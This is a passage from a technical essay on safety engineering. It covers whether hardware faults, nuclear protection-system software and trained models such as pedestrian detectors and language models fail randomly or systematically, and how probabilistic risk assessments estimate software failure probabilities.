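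*Exploring Silent Data Corruption as a Reliability Challenge in LLM Training* (2026) found that repeating the latest training step limits the damage from an error once it is detected. Detecting the error is harder, since error-correcting codes mainly protect stored data. *The Anatomy of Silent Data Corruption* (2026) also simulated faults in the logic of a graphics processor and found that most of the resulting bit-flip errors flipped more than one bit.

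### Where the five tests put them

The five tests that separate random from systematic failures give clear answers for the Pentium, but not for a defective core:

| Case | Cause | Unpredictable moment? | Repeatable? | Removable by redesign? | Predictable rate? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pentium division | Mistake | Yes | Always, on every copy | Yes | Yes, for a known operational profile |
| 386 multiplication | Mistake, plus variation between copies | Yes | Only on some copies under certain conditions | Yes | Only after tests of many copies |
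| AMD hang after 1,044 days | Mistake | No | Yes, if nobody reboots | Yes | Yes, from the running time |
| Core with a factory defect | Flaw in one copy | Yes | Often, but only on that copy | Partly, by better manufacture and testing | Roughly, across many chips |
| Core that degrades early | Flaw, then degradation | Yes | Often, but only on that copy | Partly, by better manufacture and burn-in | Roughly, across many chips |

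The failure of a core that degrades early fits IEC's definition of a random hardware failure. A core that was defective when it left the factory has not degraded, so its failure would be systematic under IEC's rule that every failure is either random or systematic. Yet replacing the chip with an identical one will almost certainly fix the problem, whereas IEC expects a systematic failure to persist after such a repair. Two chips that produce the same wrong answers could therefore fall into different categories depending on whether the flaw was already active at delivery, which the owner often cannot find out.

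A more useful question for the designer of the pressure shutdown is whether a second copy of the chip would produce the same error. Running the same program on two processors and comparing the results will usually expose a defective core, because the other core is sound. If one chip in 1,000 is defective and the defects are independent, both chips will be defective in only one pair in a million. Comparison would not have exposed the Pentium's design fault, because two faulty Pentiums would have given the same wrong answer every time.

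## Estimating software failure in nuclear risk assessments

A nuclear reactor's protection system shuts the reactor down and starts emergency cooling when pressure, temperature or water level leaves its safe range. Plants are replacing the old analogue equipment with computers. The system's four redundant channels usually run identical software, so a fault in that software may cause the same error in all four.

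IEC 61508 lets designers deal with software mistakes through development methods alone. Nuclear engineers also need a probability of software failure for their probabilistic risk assessments (PRAs), in which they estimate how often accidents would damage the reactor core. They start with an event such as a pump breakdown and multiply its frequency by the probability that each safety system then fails. Analysts who leave out software failures in the protection system are in effect assuming that the probability of such failures is zero.

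### A small event tree

The OECD Nuclear Energy Agency's *Digital I&C PSA* (2024) describes a fictional boiling-water reactor that analysts can use to compare their methods. (I&C means instrumentation and control, and PSA is another name for PRA.) The pumps that normally feed water to the reactor fail 0.05 times a year, or once in 20 years. The protection system must then send its signals, and emergency pumps and valves must respond. A much simplified event tree for this plant has three branches:

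| Does the protection system send its signals? | Do the pumps and valves work? | Outcome | Times per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| No | Irrelevant | Core damage | 0.05 × (p + 0.00008) |
| Yes | No | Core damage | 0.05 × 0.001 |
| Yes | Yes | Core safe | The rest |

Here p is the probability that software stops the signals. The other two probabilities, for the protection system's hardware and for the mechanical equipment, roughly match the agency's results. Adding the first two branches gives the core damage frequency:

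| Assumed p | Core damage frequency per year | Once in about | Share due to software |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10⁻³ | 1.04 × 10⁻⁴ | 9,600 years | 48% |
| 10⁻⁴ | 5.9 × 10⁻⁵ | 17,000 years | 8% |
| 10⁻⁵ | 5.45 × 10⁻⁵ | 18,300 years | 1% |
| Software left out | 5.4 × 10⁻⁵ | 18,500 years | 0% |

Reducing the software's failure probability p from 10⁻³ to 10⁻⁴ nearly halves the core damage frequency. Reducing it again to 10⁻⁵ has little further effect, because pump and valve failures then account for almost all of the remaining frequency. The agency found the same pattern in its much more detailed models. For this plant, an analyst therefore needs only good reason to think that p is closer to 10⁻⁴ than to 10⁻³, not a precise figure, and this is far easier to establish than aviation's 10⁻⁹ per hour.

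### Does the number mean anything?

In 1997 a committee of the US National Research Council acknowledged that software engineers disagreed about whether anyone could accurately estimate the probability of software failure. It still wanted probabilistic risk assessments to include software failures, because it considered an estimate better than ignoring them. The committee also concluded that random testing and expert judgment could put bounds on the probability. One member, Nancy Leveson of the 27-version experiment, disagreed with that conclusion.

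In 2009, Brookhaven National Laboratory, which does research for the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), convened a panel of experts who agreed that analysts can treat software failures probabilistically and include them in PRAs. *A Statistical Testing Approach for Quantifying Software Reliability* describes this work as developing "a philosophical basis for defining software failure".

In *Development of A Statistical Testing Approach for Quantifying Safety-Related Digital System*, Chu, Varuttamaseni and colleagues (2017) apply much the same reasoning as Littlewood's to nuclear plants. They add that the probability of software failure depends on the accident. A burst coolant pipe and a leaking steam generator produce different patterns of pressure and temperature, which exercise different parts of the program, so one protection system may need several failure probabilities in the same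 probabilistic risk assessment.

Opponents such as Daniels and Tudor have a weaker case here than for most software, and Littlewood and Strigini report that nuclear engineers widely accept the Bernoulli model for protection systems. A more serious worry is that when an analyst multiplies a guess about software by a well-measured pump failure rate, the product looks as well supported as the pump figure. Repeating the calculation with several values of p, as in the table above, shows how much the result depends on the guess.

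### Standard values and expert judgment

In *International case study comparing PSA modeling approaches for nuclear digital I&C*, Porthin, Shin and colleagues (2023) find no consensus on how to estimate software failure probabilities and very little failure data. They report that analysts typically use a standard value or ask experts. For the study's fictional reactor, the analysts assumed a failure probability of 10⁻⁴ per demand for each application program, which contains the safety logic, and 10⁻⁵ for each piece of operating or platform software. They chose these values because everyone considered the order of magnitude reasonable.

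The French electricity company EDF can include a protection system in its PRA early in the design by using default or target values from standards. This is practical, but it treats a requirement as an estimate. If a standard requires 10⁻⁴ and the analyst enters 10⁻⁴, the PRA cannot show that the software fell short. Bishop's objection to reading a failure rate from a SIL also applies here.

Bäckström, Holmberg and colleagues (2014), in *Quantification of reactor protection system software reliability*, try to give the judgment a firmer basis by combining indirect evidence about the software with direct evidence of how it has performed. A long failure-free record can correct a pessimistic first guess, but when a new program has hardly any record, the result still depends mostly on the first guess.

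### Testing with simulated accidents

The best-known case of a measured software failure probability is Sizewell B, a pressurised-water reactor in England. Its main protection system uses software, but a separate hard-wired system backs it up, so the designers needed a PFD no worse than 10⁻³ from the software-based system. By the 3/p rule, showing this takes 3,000 failure-free demands for 95% confidence, or about 4,600 for 99%. Littlewood and Strigini report that statistical testing eventually demonstrated the target with high confidence. The hard-wired backup made this feasible. If the software-based system had been the only protection and had needed a PFD of 10⁻⁶, 95% confidence would have required three million failure-free demands.

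Chu and colleagues applied the same idea to a control system at Idaho National Laboratory's Advanced Test Reactor, where it can shut the reactor down if something goes wrong in an experimental cooling loop. They took realistic demands from the reactor's existing PRA:

1. They listed the combinations of equipment failures that would call on the control system and drew a sample from them.
2. They calculated how pressure, temperature and flow would change in each case, using a simulation program called RELAP5.
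3. They fed the resulting signals to the control system and recorded whether and when it sent a shutdown signal.

Chu and colleagues ran 10,000 tests and triggered no software defect or random hardware failure. This supports a probability of failure on demand below 3 × 10⁻⁴ with 95% confidence. Some shutdown signals came slightly early or late, which they attribute to inaccuracy in the modules that convert signals between analogue and digital form.

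They also saw one possible failure that they could not reproduce, and traced it to how they had set up the test equipment. Failure to recur is not enough reason to dismiss a result, because a timing fault such as the lost update may also disappear on the next run. Counting this result as a real failure would raise the 95% limit only to 4.7 × 10⁻⁴, so excluding it makes little difference to the PRA.

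The total number of tests matters less if an analyst wants a separate probability for each accident sequence. A sequence that accounts for 1% of the sample gets about 100 tests, which can support a PFD no lower than 0.03. The tests also leave out any failure missing from the PRA, such as an overlooked way for the cooling loop to fail.

### Estimates from the development process

Testing requires a finished system, so for software still in development, analysts have tried Bayesian belief networks, which are diagrams of linked uncertain quantities. The analyst attaches a table of probabilities to each link and updates the whole network as evidence comes in. Chu, Varuttamaseni and colleagues (2018), in *Developing a Bayesian Belief Network Model*, used one to estimate the probability of software failure in a protection system from assessments of how well developers had worked.

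Suppose an analyst is 80% sure that a team did good work. Good work would leave an average of 0.1 defects in the program and poor work would leave 1. Each defect, the analyst thinks, would defeat one demand in 1,000. The estimated PFD is

(0.8 × 0.1 + 0.2 × 1) × 10⁻³ = 2.8 × 10⁻⁴

An independent review then finds very few mistakes, which has a 60% chance of happening if the work was good and a 20% chance if it was poor. Bayes' rule raises the probability of good work to 0.48 ÷ (0.48 + 0.04), or 92%, and the PFD falls to about 1.7 × 10⁻⁴.

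The arithmetic of the update is sound, but every input is an expert's opinion. If each defect actually causes a failure on one demand in 100, both answers are ten times too low, and no review of the developers' work would reveal this. Experts also have to supply many opinions. If the quality of a design depends on five factors, each rated good, average or poor, they must consider 243 combinations. Littlewood, Strigini and colleagues (1998) completed a table of such combinations for one part of a nuclear safety assessment in *Examination of Bayesian Belief Network for Safety Assessment of Nuclear Computer-based Systems*, and found that its size raised difficult questions about how to obtain the numbers.

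Idaho National Laboratory's method, BAHAMAS, starts from human error. Its name is short for Bayesian and Human Reliability Analysis-Aided Method for the Reliability Analysis of Software. Shorthill, Bao and colleagues, in *A novel approach for software reliability analysis*, combine a belief network with human reliability analysis, the established way of estimating how often people make mistakes in a task. The calculation has three main parts:

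- The analyst estimates the chance that somebody introduced a defect during development, for instance by misreading a requirement, and that nobody removed it.
- The analyst divides the defects into types and estimates how likely each type is to cause a particular failure, such as a missing shutdown signal. Idaho National Laboratory's *Software Failure Modes* derives these links by classifying existing defect data.
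- The analyst estimates how much of the failure probability redundant programs share.

Idaho National Laboratory intends BAHAMAS for cases with little test or operating data. Analysts using it must say where they think a defect would come from, and developers can act on that information. But human reliability analysis was developed for plant operators, whose tasks are mostly short and well defined, unlike writing a specification. Data on defects in other programs may also be a poor guide to defects in a small, thoroughly checked protection program. A BAHAMAS estimate is therefore more useful for comparing two designs than for establishing that either has a PFD below 10⁻⁴.

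### Why identical software dominates

A typical protection system acts if at least two of its four channels call for action, so it fails only if three or more channels fail. Suppose the software in each channel has a PFD of 10⁻⁴. If the channels failed independently, the probability of losing three or more would be about

4 × (10⁻⁴)³ = 4 × 10⁻¹²

The four channels run the same program on nearly the same readings, so a mistake in one will normally defeat all four. The probability of failure therefore stays at 10⁻⁴, which is 25 million times higher than if the channels failed independently. In the β-factor model, β is 1.

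Most of the teams that modelled the fictional reactor assumed that identical programs always fail together (a β of 1). VTT, a Finnish research centre, calculated a probability of 2.4 × 10⁻⁴ that the protection system would fail to send the signal for a scram, or emergency shutdown. Without shared software failures, the figure was 0.8 × 10⁻⁴, so that assumption accounted for two-thirds of the total.

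Porthin and colleagues suggest that analysts could sometimes justify a lower β, for example when two copies of an operating system run different safety functions with slightly different cycle times. A lower β is plausible for a timing fault like the lost update, but not for a mistyped limit.

A β of 1 is not always the cautious choice either. EDF varied β, which sets how strongly software failures in different safety functions are linked. As β fell from 1 to 0, the probability of losing the scram signal fell from 3.5 × 10⁻⁴ to 2.5 × 10⁻⁴, but the core damage frequency rose from 6.8 × 10⁻⁵ to 7.3 × 10⁻⁵ per year. The fictional plant has no substitute for some of its functions, so losing any one of them damages the core. The analyst counts a single mistake that disables them all only once, but has to add their failure probabilities if each can fail separately.

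The usual remedy for shared failures is diversity. Each channel of the fictional system contains two subsystems, and either can order a scram. When VTT assumed that the subsystems had nothing in common, the probability of losing the scram signal fell from 2.4 × 10⁻⁴ to 2.5 × 10⁻⁷.

That is a best case. *An approach to modeling postulated software common cause failures* proposes that even diverse programs may share defects because their developers make the same kinds of mistake, and Knight and Leveson's results support this. If 1% of the software failures remained common to both subsystems, those shared failures would add 1.6 × 10⁻⁶, over six times the calculated total.

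### Six teams and one plant

The fictional reactor comes from a benchmark called DIGMAP, which the Nuclear Energy Agency ran from 2017 to 2021. An earlier agency project, DIGREL, had given analysts a common way to describe digital failures at five levels of detail, from the complete protection system through divisions, units and modules to basic components. DIGMAP's participants modelled failures down to the level of modules, such as a processor board or a communication link, because modelling every component would have made the calculation unmanageable.

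Six organisations each modelled the same plant. They shared one model of the pumps and valves, so any differences came from the digital equipment.

| Team | Basic events in model | Core damage frequency per year | Probability of losing the scram signal | Software's share of complete protection-system loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EDF, France | 64 | 6.3 × 10⁻⁵ | 2.5 × 10⁻⁴ | 66–70% |
| VTT, Finland | 72 | 6.3 × 10⁻⁵ | 2.4 × 10⁻⁴ | 66–70% |
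| KAERI, South Korea | 2,664 | 6.3 × 10⁻⁵ | 2.4 × 10⁻⁴ | 66–70% |
| GRS, Germany | 460 | 6.7 × 10⁻⁵ | 3.2 × 10⁻⁴ | Under 4% |
| ÚJV, Czechia | 5,857 | 7.3 × 10⁻⁵ | 4.5 × 10⁻⁴ | 15% |
| NRG, Netherlands | 5,546 | 7.8 × 10⁻⁵ | 5.4 × 10⁻⁴ | 29% |

The highest core damage frequency is only 24% above the lowest. EDF's model, with 64 events, gave almost the same result as KAERI's more detailed one, with 2,664. But the teams disagreed widely about the cause. EDF's results would lead a plant manager to try to improve the software, while GRS's would give little reason to consider it.

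The difference came from a few modelling choices. GRS combined hardware and software failures before accounting for common-cause failures, which gave software a β of about 4%. ÚJV read the assumed 10⁻⁴ as the total for all the application software in a subsystem, while others applied it to each program.

The largest difference came from the treatment of the system's 16 identical input modules, not from software. The modules can fail in 65,535 combinations, more than PRA programs can handle. NRG and ÚJV used a shortcut that counted any four failures as the loss of all 16, although most such combinations would leave the system working. This made the modules' contribution about ten times higher than in the other models. After adjustment for all these choices, the six core damage frequencies agreed to within 1%.

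Because the participants had agreed on the software probabilities beforehand, their similar results show that competent analysts get the same answer from the same assumptions, not that a real PRA is accurate to 24%. Porthin and colleagues also report "extreme variability" in the first results, before the teams decided which components could fail together. If each team had chosen its own p between 10⁻³ and 10⁻⁵, that choice alone could have changed the core damage frequency by nearly a factor of two and the probability of losing the scram signal by a factor of 12.

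A follow-up benchmark, DIGMORE, began in 2022 with a more realistic plant. Tyrväinen and Björkman's *Probabilistic risk model for digital I&C architecture* (2024) presents a preliminary model of that plant, including a second, diverse protection system and a hard-wired backup. Common cause failures remain the hardest to model. VTT's *Probabilistic risk assessment of a digital I&C architecture* includes only these failures and high-level events in the PRA itself and does the complex calculations separately.

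### Whether a plant needs a diverse backup

American regulators long avoided relying on estimates of software failure probability. A 1993 policy required applicants to assume that a common fault could disable a digital protection system. If losing the system would prevent a safety function from being performed, applicants had to provide a different means of performing that function, however unlikely they thought the fault was.

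In August 2022 the NRC's staff proposed a second option. Dorman (2022), in *Expansion of Current Policy on Potential Common-Cause Failures*, asked the commissioners to let applicants use risk assessment to show that they had enough protection, even without a diverse automatic backup. The commissioners approved the change, with edits, on 25 May 2023. Applicants can still follow the old path, as NRC's *Proposed Expanded Policy for Digital I&C CCFs* sets out. In May 2024 the NRC released its *Final Revision to Standard Review Plan Branch Technical Position 7-19* (2024), the guidance for staff who review applications.

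The new path makes the software failure probability, p, matter more. In the small event tree, software causes core damage in a plant without a backup 0.05 × p times a year. That is 5 × 10⁻⁵ if p is 10⁻³ and 5 × 10⁻⁷ if p is 10⁻⁵. The NRC's general guidance on changes to existing plants treats an increase in core damage frequency of less than 10⁻⁶ per year as very small and would not normally consider one above 10⁻⁵. Under that guidance, a backup is essential if p is 10⁻³ but looks unnecessary if p is 10⁻⁵. Testing can distinguish between 10⁻³ and 10⁻⁴, but an applicant who needs to show that p is 10⁻⁵ would have to pass 300,000 tests or rely heavily on judgment.

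The Nuclear Energy Institute (NEI), the US industry's trade association, has proposed a method in NEI 20-07 that depends less on a value for p. The method uses the PRA to identify where a failure would matter most. Engineers then apply a hazard analysis from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology to find unsafe behaviour and to design controls against it. This is closer to how IEC 61508 treats systematic failures.

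The nuclear industry's own general standard for control and protection equipment, IEC 61513, also still emphasises requirements and development. Its third edition (IEC, 2026), which replaces the 2011 edition, specifies a safety life cycle for the plant's equipment as a whole and another for each system. The main changes align the standard with newer international nuclear standards, and none adds a method for estimating p.

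## Whether the errors of trained models are random or systematic

An engineer can identify the design faults in ordinary programs and chips, such as a mistyped limit, a missing lock or five wrong cells in a table. A trained model can give wrong answers without containing a fault of this kind.

Consider a detector that examines pictures from a car's front camera and reports whether a pedestrian is ahead, so that the car can brake. Its developers write a program with millions of adjustable numbers, called parameters, and collect N pictures that people have labelled "pedestrian" or "no pedestrian". A training procedure then adjusts the parameters to make the average error on those pictures small:

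average error = (1/N) × Σ L(f(xᵢ), yᵢ)

Here f(xᵢ) is the detector's answer for picture i, yᵢ is the label, and L measures how far the answer is from the label. Delseny, Gabreau and colleagues (2021) write in *Machine Learning in Certified Systems* that data determine the behaviour of such a component, whereas instructions determine that of ordinary software.

Even a correctly built detector will make errors. Delseny and colleagues, a group largely from French aerospace, rail and car companies, give three reasons. The chosen type of model may be unable to represent the right answer for every picture, the training pictures are only a sample of what the car will meet, and the training procedure may stop before it finds the best parameters. *Safety Integrity Framework for Automated Driving* (Werling, Faller and colleagues, 2025) describes the methods behind a BMW system that lets drivers look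 away from the road in motorway traffic jams. It gives the example of a requirement to detect any pedestrian within 50 metres and locate them to within 1 metre. No current system can do this every time, so thorough testing will always find violations.

Nobody can write a complete specification for the detector either. Salay, Queiroz and Czarnecki (2017), in *An Analysis of ISO 26262*, note that rules can only partly define a human category like "pedestrian". A rule that pedestrians are under 9 feet tall would filter out some false alarms but would not distinguish a person from a postbox. When the detector misses a pedestrian, the computer may have done every multiplication correctly, and no single parameter is wrong in the way 100 bar was wrong.

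Trained models can also have ordinary faults. For example, a connection in the network may change at random during use. Salay and colleagues attribute this problem to the software that runs the network, and the existing rules for software cover it.

### Three errors of a pedestrian detector

Suppose labellers marked wheelchair users as vehicles in the training pictures. The detector then reports "no pedestrian" whenever a wheelchair user crosses the road. This fault is much like the mistyped limit, because somebody made a mistake, the error recurs, and correcting the labels and retraining should remove it. Petersen, Potdevin and colleagues (2022) likewise compare biased training data to an ordinary software bug in *Responsible and Regulatory Conform Machine Learning for Medicine*.

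Next, a person in an inflatable dinosaur costume crosses the road. No training picture showed anything similar, and the detector misses the person. Developers cannot photograph everything, so it is debatable whether anybody made a mistake. They can retrain the detector on pictures of costumes, but that would not help it detect a person carrying a large mirror. They also cannot estimate how often a particular object will appear if nobody has thought of it, only how often unfamiliar objects of all kinds will appear. If 20 kinds of object each appear exactly once in a million recorded encounters, the Good–Turing estimate, which is standard in statistics, is that about one encounter in 50,000 will involve a kind missing from the record.

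The third error comes from sensor noise. In dim light the camera's reading of each pixel fluctuates, so two pictures of the same scene differ slightly. Suppose the detector gives each picture a score and reports a pedestrian if the score is above 0.5. If one pedestrian's scores vary around 0.55 with a standard deviation of 0.05, the detector misses that person in about 16% of pictures. If the noise in successive pictures is independent, the chance of ten misses in a row is about one in 100 million, whereas for the wheelchair user ten misses in a row are as likely as one.

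Ordinary noise involves neither degradation nor a mistake, so it is as hard to classify under IEC's scheme as a bit flipped by a cosmic ray. *Exteroceptive Sensor Faults in Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) classes a light sensor's loss of sensitivity as a random hardware failure, but scattering by particles in the air as a performance limitation. Miscalibration due to ageing may be classed as either.

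### One prompt, several answers

Language models add a complication, because the same question can produce different answers. Suppose a company uses one to classify drivers' accident reports by whether a pedestrian was involved. The company asks the model the same question about one report ten times and gets nine right answers and one wrong one.

Most of this variation is deliberate. A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time and calculates a probability for each possible next token. The program then draws one at random, weighted by probability, as *The Non-Determinism of Small LLMs* (2025) explains. A setting called temperature controls how strongly the draw favours likely tokens. At temperature T, a token with original probability p gets a new probability proportional to p^(1/T). The table below shows how often the answer is wrong for two reports if the only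 possible answers are "yes" and "no".

| Temperature | Wrong answers if the right token has p = 0.9 | Wrong answers if the right token has p = 0.4 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 25% | 55% |
| 1 | 10% | 60% |
| 0.5 | 1.2% | 69% |
| 0 (always the likeliest token) | 0% | 100% |

Setting the temperature to zero removes the random draw but not necessarily the error. For the second report, it turns an error in 60% of samples into one that occurs every time.

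In practice, even temperature zero does not guarantee identical answers. Computers round their results, so the order of additions can change the total. In ordinary computer arithmetic, (10²⁰ − 10²⁰) + 1 gives 1, but 10²⁰ + (−10²⁰ + 1) gives 0, because the 1 is lost in rounding. A server processes requests from many users in batches, and the size of a batch can change the order of the additions. Willison (2025) quotes researchers at Thinking Machines Lab, an AI company, who identified varying server load, and therefore batch size, as the main reason that answers differ. *The Token Not Taken* (2026) explains that the calculation can be deterministic for a given batch. A user cannot know which other requests will share that batch. As with the lost update in the two-thread controller, the same input gives the same result only if "input" includes conditions that people rarely record.

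The rounding differences matter most when no token is close to certain. *Beyond Reproducibility* (2026) reports a negligible effect on token probabilities near 0 or 1 and a significant one between 0.2 and 0.8. A choice between two tokens shows why. If rounding shifts the gap between their underlying scores by a small amount δ, the probability p of one token changes by about p(1 − p)δ, which is about 25 times larger at p = 0.5 than at p = 0.99.

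Engineers can remove the effect of batching by fixing the order of the additions, but this slows the server down. In one *LLM-42* (2026) test, a single request that needed a repeatable answer cut the output of the whole batch by 56%. Even when requests are sent one at a time, answers can change if the server reuses stored work from an earlier request, an effect examined in *Same Request, Different Answer* (2026).

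Here are the results of the five tests for all these errors, with the two sources of variation in language models listed separately:

| Error | Cause | Unpredictable moment? | Repeatable? | Removable by redesign? | Predictable rate? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mislabelled wheelchair users | Mistake | Yes | Yes | Yes, by correcting the labels and retraining | Only by someone who knows of the mistake |
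| Dinosaur costume | Gap in the data | Yes | Usually | Yes, but other gaps remain | Only for unfamiliar objects as a whole |
| Sensor noise | Physical fluctuation | Yes | Only if someone replays the same picture | Partly, with a better camera | Yes, from tests in the same light |
| Language model, random draw | Deliberate choice, plus a model that gives the wrong token some probability | Yes | Only with the same random seed | The variation, but not always the error | Yes, by repeating the prompt |
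| Language model, batching | Rounding and server design | Yes | Only in an identical batch | The variation, at a cost in speed | Only for a known server load |

None of these errors results from hardware degradation, so none is a random hardware failure under the IEC's definition. Only the labelling mistake clearly fits the definition of a systematic failure.

### The case for calling them systematic

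The IEC notes that every failure is either random or systematic, so if the errors of trained models are not random, they would have to be systematic. Petersen and colleagues draw this inference, but add that IEC 61508 does not explicitly specify how to classify machine learning failures.

Engineers using failure modes and effects analysis list the ways each part can fail. This and similar methods suit hardware because engineers know what each part should do and how often it breaks. In *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems*, Heidy Khlaaf of the security company Trail of Bits argues that such methods do not uncover the design problems behind the failures of software and trained models. This matters for the pedestrian detector because a miss rate of 1% looks the same whether the misses are scattered among all pedestrians or are all wheelchair users, but the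 developers can remove the misses by correcting a label only in the second case.

Salay and colleagues also see no need for a new kind of failure analysis. They accept that machine learning brings new faults, for instance in the layout of a network, the learning algorithm or the training set. But they argue that each of these can only cause the model to give a wrong output for some input, which is how most software fails. They apply the same reasoning to a car trained by rewards and penalties that learns to avoid the penalty for driving too close by exploiting weaknesses in its sensors. The failure is strange, but they trace it to a fault in the reward.

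The argument is strong wherever an investigation would find something to correct, but weaker for the dinosaur costume. If leaving that picture out of the training set was a fault, then every finite training set is faulty, and developers can no longer use the word "fault" to tell good work from bad.

### Whether retraining eliminates an error

IEC also defines a systematic failure as one that a change of design or process can eliminate. A programmer can change the limit from 100 bar to 10 without altering the rest of the program, but retraining the detector with corrected labels may change every parameter. Salay and colleagues explain that training can reach any of several solutions, which may differ greatly in structure even when they behave similarly. A slightly different training set, or even a second run on the same one, can lead to a different solution.

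A better average can therefore hide new errors. Suppose the old detector misses 100 of 10,000 test pedestrians. The retrained version finds 60 of those 100 but misses 40 people whom the old one found:

misses after retraining = 100 − 60 + 40 = 80

The new version is 20% better overall, but half of its misses are regressions, meaning errors on cases the previous version handled correctly. The update could make the car more dangerous in a town where those 40 kinds of pedestrian are common.

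There is evidence that training is this unstable. Petersen and colleagues cite work by D'Amour and colleagues, who found that models with similar scores on test data from the same source as the training data can perform very differently in the real world. Seemingly unimportant details, such as the random seed used in training, can affect which model the developers get. D'Amour and colleagues compared alternative models rather than successive versions of one product, but a developer who retrains draws from the same range of possible models.

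A model's performance can change without retraining. *Same Request, Different Answer* cites a study in which benchmark scores shifted by up to 16.6 points when only the software running the model changed. Engineers therefore have reason to repeat their tests after a server update, even if the model's parameters stay fixed.

Retraining can eliminate a particular error, so the definition fits the errors involving wheelchair users. But developers may not be able to eliminate all of a model's errors one by one. Werling and colleagues consider this the most serious obstacle to using ISO 26262 for automated driving, because engineers who follow it are supposed to resolve every error they identify.

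### The case for a random part

Delseny and colleagues argue that trained models have random errors as well as systematic ones, and that current software standards therefore do not apply to them. They start from measurement theory, in which a random error varies between repeated measurements and a systematic error stays the same. They then match systematic error to bias, which in machine learning is error from wrong assumptions in the learning method, and random error to variance, which is error from sensitivity to small changes in the training data.

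This match is doubtful for a detector already in a car. Variance describes how much the detector would have differed if the developers had trained it on other pictures. Delseny and colleagues consider only models that finish learning before they enter service, so every car gets the same parameters and should make the same error on the same picture. The variation arises once, during development, much as it does for a bad production batch. Delseny and colleagues also deliberately replace "failure" with "error" when they quote ISO 26262's definition of a random hardware failure, which makes a definition about hardware look closer to one about measurements.

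They could make a better argument from another quantity they describe, the Bayes risk, which is the lowest average error any model could achieve on a task. Suppose a person and a signpost 80 metres away at night both appear as the same dark smudge, and 3% of such smudges are people. Whatever a detector reports for that smudge, it will be wrong at least 3% of the time, and more training data won't lower that minimum. This part of the error is random in the ordinary sense. But an infrared camera might separate the two, so the 3% is a property of the camera and task together, not of the model alone.

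*Towards Probability-based Safety Verification of Systems with Components from Machine Learning* (2020) instead compares trained models to hardware. Hardware's probability of failure varies with temperature, and a trained model's probability of error might similarly differ between day and night. The analogy is reasonable, but it supports giving the detector a probability of failure, not calling its failures random in IEC's sense. As Littlewood argued for ordinary software, uncertainty about which inputs will arrive is enough to justify using a probability of failure.

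### Uncertainty in the world and uncertainty from lack of data

Statisticians distinguish aleatoric (or aleatory) uncertainty, which comes from chance in the world, from epistemic uncertainty, which comes from lack of knowledge. Littlewood saw aleatoric uncertainty in software failures. Werling and colleagues give a pedestrian stepping into the lane and a brake failure as examples of aleatoric uncertainty. Their example of epistemic uncertainty is the exact diameter of a car's wheels, which the car can measure more accurately as it drives.

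They find both kinds in a pedestrian detector. Whether it will miss the next pedestrian is aleatoric, and the rate at which it misses pedestrians is epistemic. If three sensors miss 0, 1 and 2 of 1,000 pedestrians, and the engineers start with no opinion about the rates, they should estimate

miss rate = (misses + 1) ÷ (encounters + 2) = 1/1,002, 2/1,002 and 3/1,002

More encounters would make these estimates more precise but would not reveal which pedestrian a sensor will miss next.

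Aleatoric uncertainty does not correspond to random hardware failure, nor epistemic uncertainty to systematic failure. The feed valve on the pressure vessel fails randomly but involves both kinds of uncertainty, since nobody knows when it will stick and its failure rate is only an estimate. The mistyped limit is a systematic fault and also involves both, because engineers do not know that the fault is there or when the pressure will next pass 10 bar. Sensor noise is a clear case of aleatoric uncertainty, but it is not a hardware failure because nothing has degraded.

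Trained models blur the distinction further because their developers can use data in two ways. Testing the detector on another 10,000 pictures of pedestrians gives a more precise estimate of its miss rate, while training it on those pictures changes the rate, so the earlier estimate no longer applies. Werling and colleagues acknowledge that the two kinds can be hard to tell apart but do not consider the distinction crucial, since engineers can include both in one estimate of risk.

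### Functions that work as designed

The car industry has a third category. ISO's *Road vehicles — Safety of the intended functionality* (ISO 21448, 2022) covers hazards that a vehicle can cause even without the faults ISO 26262 addresses. The 2021 draft of the standard calls the underlying weakness a functional insufficiency. This is either a gap in the specification, such as a missing rule for an uncommon road sign, or a limit on performance. It becomes dangerous when the car meets a triggering condition.

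Burton (2022), in *A causal model of safety assurance for machine learning*, applies this idea to trained models by separating the steps between a cause and a failure. For the pedestrian detector they might be:

1. The training set has few pictures of people partly hidden by parked cars (cause).
2. The detector recognises people reliably only when their legs are visible (insufficiency).
3. A child steps out from behind a van (triggering condition).
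4. The detector reports "no pedestrian" (erroneous output).
5. A later check, which compares several pictures in a row, does not correct the error, and the car fails to brake (failure).

The main advantage of Burton's model is that developers don't have to find a wrong parameter. They can instead add pictures at step 1, test for the weakness at step 2 or improve the check at step 5. As with the trip program, the failure rate depends on the operational profile. Burton warns that nobody can fully describe that profile for real roads, so any measured rate is an approximation.

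ISO concedes that "one could interpret" functional insufficiencies as systematic faults. It keeps them separate because they need different measures, and because ISO 26262 is based on the assumption that the intended function is safe. The category is therefore practical, and its boundary is unclear. The dinosaur costume and the sensor noise fit it easily. The mislabelling of wheelchair users is harder to place because it is both a human mistake in development, like a software bug, and a defect in the training data, where Burton looks for the causes of insufficiencies.

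Werling and colleagues object that a car company then has to keep two sets of safety documents consistent, although much of the engineering is the same. For example, a second type of sensor protects against both a broken camera and a camera that cannot see in fog. They also dislike the standard's name, since nobody intends a car to fail to detect a pedestrian. One of them works for the certifier exida, but the duplication they describe does create extra work. They still treat failures differently, estimating probabilities for performance limits and relying mainly on development methods for software faults.

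Engineers can classify a trained model's errors separately from random hardware failures and still include both in the same calculation. *Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance* (2025) presents a fault tree, a diagram of the events that can combine to cause a failure, for a braking system that uses a trained sign detector. The tree includes random hardware failures and the detector's errors as separate events, with the detector's errors labelled as insufficient performance.

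## Failure rates and development rules for trained models

Under IEC 61508, a pedestrian detector is software, so its developers would rely on prescribed methods rather than a failure rate. But they would find little in it to examine with several of the most important methods.

### Checks that stop working

The program in the pressure shutdown compares a reading with 10 bar. A reviewer can read the line that makes the comparison, trace it to the written requirement, and test it at 9.9 and 10.1 bar. The pedestrian detector's code is mostly loops that multiply and add numbers. A reviewer can confirm that the loops are correct without learning which pedestrians the detector will miss, because that depends on millions of parameters set by training rather than written by a programmer.

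Coverage requirements are too easy to satisfy for a neural network, because it runs nearly all its code on every picture. Testing it on a single photograph of an empty road could almost achieve the statement coverage that DO-178C requires at level C.

*Safety design concepts for statistical machine learning components* (Morikawa and Matsubara, 2020) reviews the usual development activities and finds similar problems with most of them. Developers cannot derive a complete set of tests, because nobody can fully specify the right outputs. They can rarely find the root cause of a wrong answer. They also cannot tell which behaviour retraining has affected, so they have to revalidate the whole system every time.

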